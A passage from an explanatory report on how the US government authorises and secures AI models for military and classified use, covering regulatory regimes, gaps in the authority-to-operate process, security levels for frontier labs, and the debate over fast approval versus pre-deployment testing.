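| Self-regulation with help | Low | Low | A job applicant working for a foreign service | Anything the company didn't look for |

None of the four would have done much about the problems in the Army's prototype. They regulate companies that develop models, while the Army's problems came from how it and its contractors combined many products. The ordinary authorisation process already covered that, and an authorising official found the problems.

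An authority to operate (ATO) leaves a gap. Mitch and colleagues note that companies can offer models to agencies through government-approved clouds without applying the full set of security controls to their own development environments. The government may therefore thoroughly check where a model runs but barely check where it was trained, which is where someone would steal the original weights or poison the data. Authorisation for federal use addresses this gap directly.

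But in that proposal's illustrative tiers, RAND's researchers suggest the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle secret or top secret data. Commentators put frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, so if the government applied the tiers as written, no leading closed model could stay on a classified network. The government would have to grant waivers, lower the requirements or do without those models. A workable version would probably require SL3 now and set dates for SL4 and SL5.

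Enforcement is difficult too. The main penalty under federal authorisation is to withdraw it, and the Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude shows how slow that can be. The Microsoft case suggests that two features of the government-enforced model are worth copying even without a new law. Inspectors would visit a company to compare its security plan with what its staff do, and a whistleblower's report, such as Tom Schiller's about the escorts, could trigger an audit.

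Mitch and colleagues couldn't say which regime produces the best security, because the organisations under these rules publish little about how secure they are. The researchers' ratings are informed judgements. The same shortage of data affects the ATO.

### Is approval too slow or too fast?

The argument for approving systems quickly rests on the war the Army expects to fight. An Army leader quoted in *Army leaders*, an article on the U.S. Army's website, said the biggest risk to national security was "not moving too fast. It's not moving fast enough". Anduril reported that in one live-fire exercise, a crew using the new system fired in seconds while a crew on older equipment struggled with delays. Slow approval also weakens security, because people who lack an approved tool tend to use an unapproved one, as they did with messaging apps.

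Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands a division testing NGC2, told reporters that if the Army built the whole platform and then took it apart to scan it, "It would take forever." Rough arithmetic supports him. If 40 applications each produced 200 findings, and each finding took half an hour to review, the review would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Scanning each application as it arrives is much quicker.

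In February 2026 the Pentagon was also pushing AI companies to make their tools available on classified networks with fewer limits on use, according to a Reuters report summarised in Particle.news' *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*.

Some people inside the system also criticise this pace. Chiulli, whose job was to approve the Army's prototype, described a rush without oversight. Garrett Shoemaker, who runs an Army software centre, wants modern, automated security that works much faster, but he told a forum in June that delivering software securely was just as important as delivering it quickly (U.S. Army, *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum*, 2026).

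Much of the disagreement is about how far monitoring after approval can replace testing before it. Continuous authorisation depends on logs and access controls, which Chiulli found missing from the prototype, so an official who had granted it then would have had almost nothing to monitor. The safeguards that allow quick updates have to be put in place and tested first, without rushing.

Monitoring can catch an application that starts behaving strangely, as the Army's tools did, and staff can then restore a clean copy. But it can't undo a leak, so a secret network should require more testing beforehand than a portal for sensitive unclassified work.

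A reasonable compromise is for DISA and the NSA to spend months reviewing the environment, including the network boundaries, the logs and each user's permissions. A new model could then replace an old one within days or weeks, provided it got the same narrow access. The agencies would repeat the long review whenever someone wanted to let a model read email, run other programs or reach a new set of documents.
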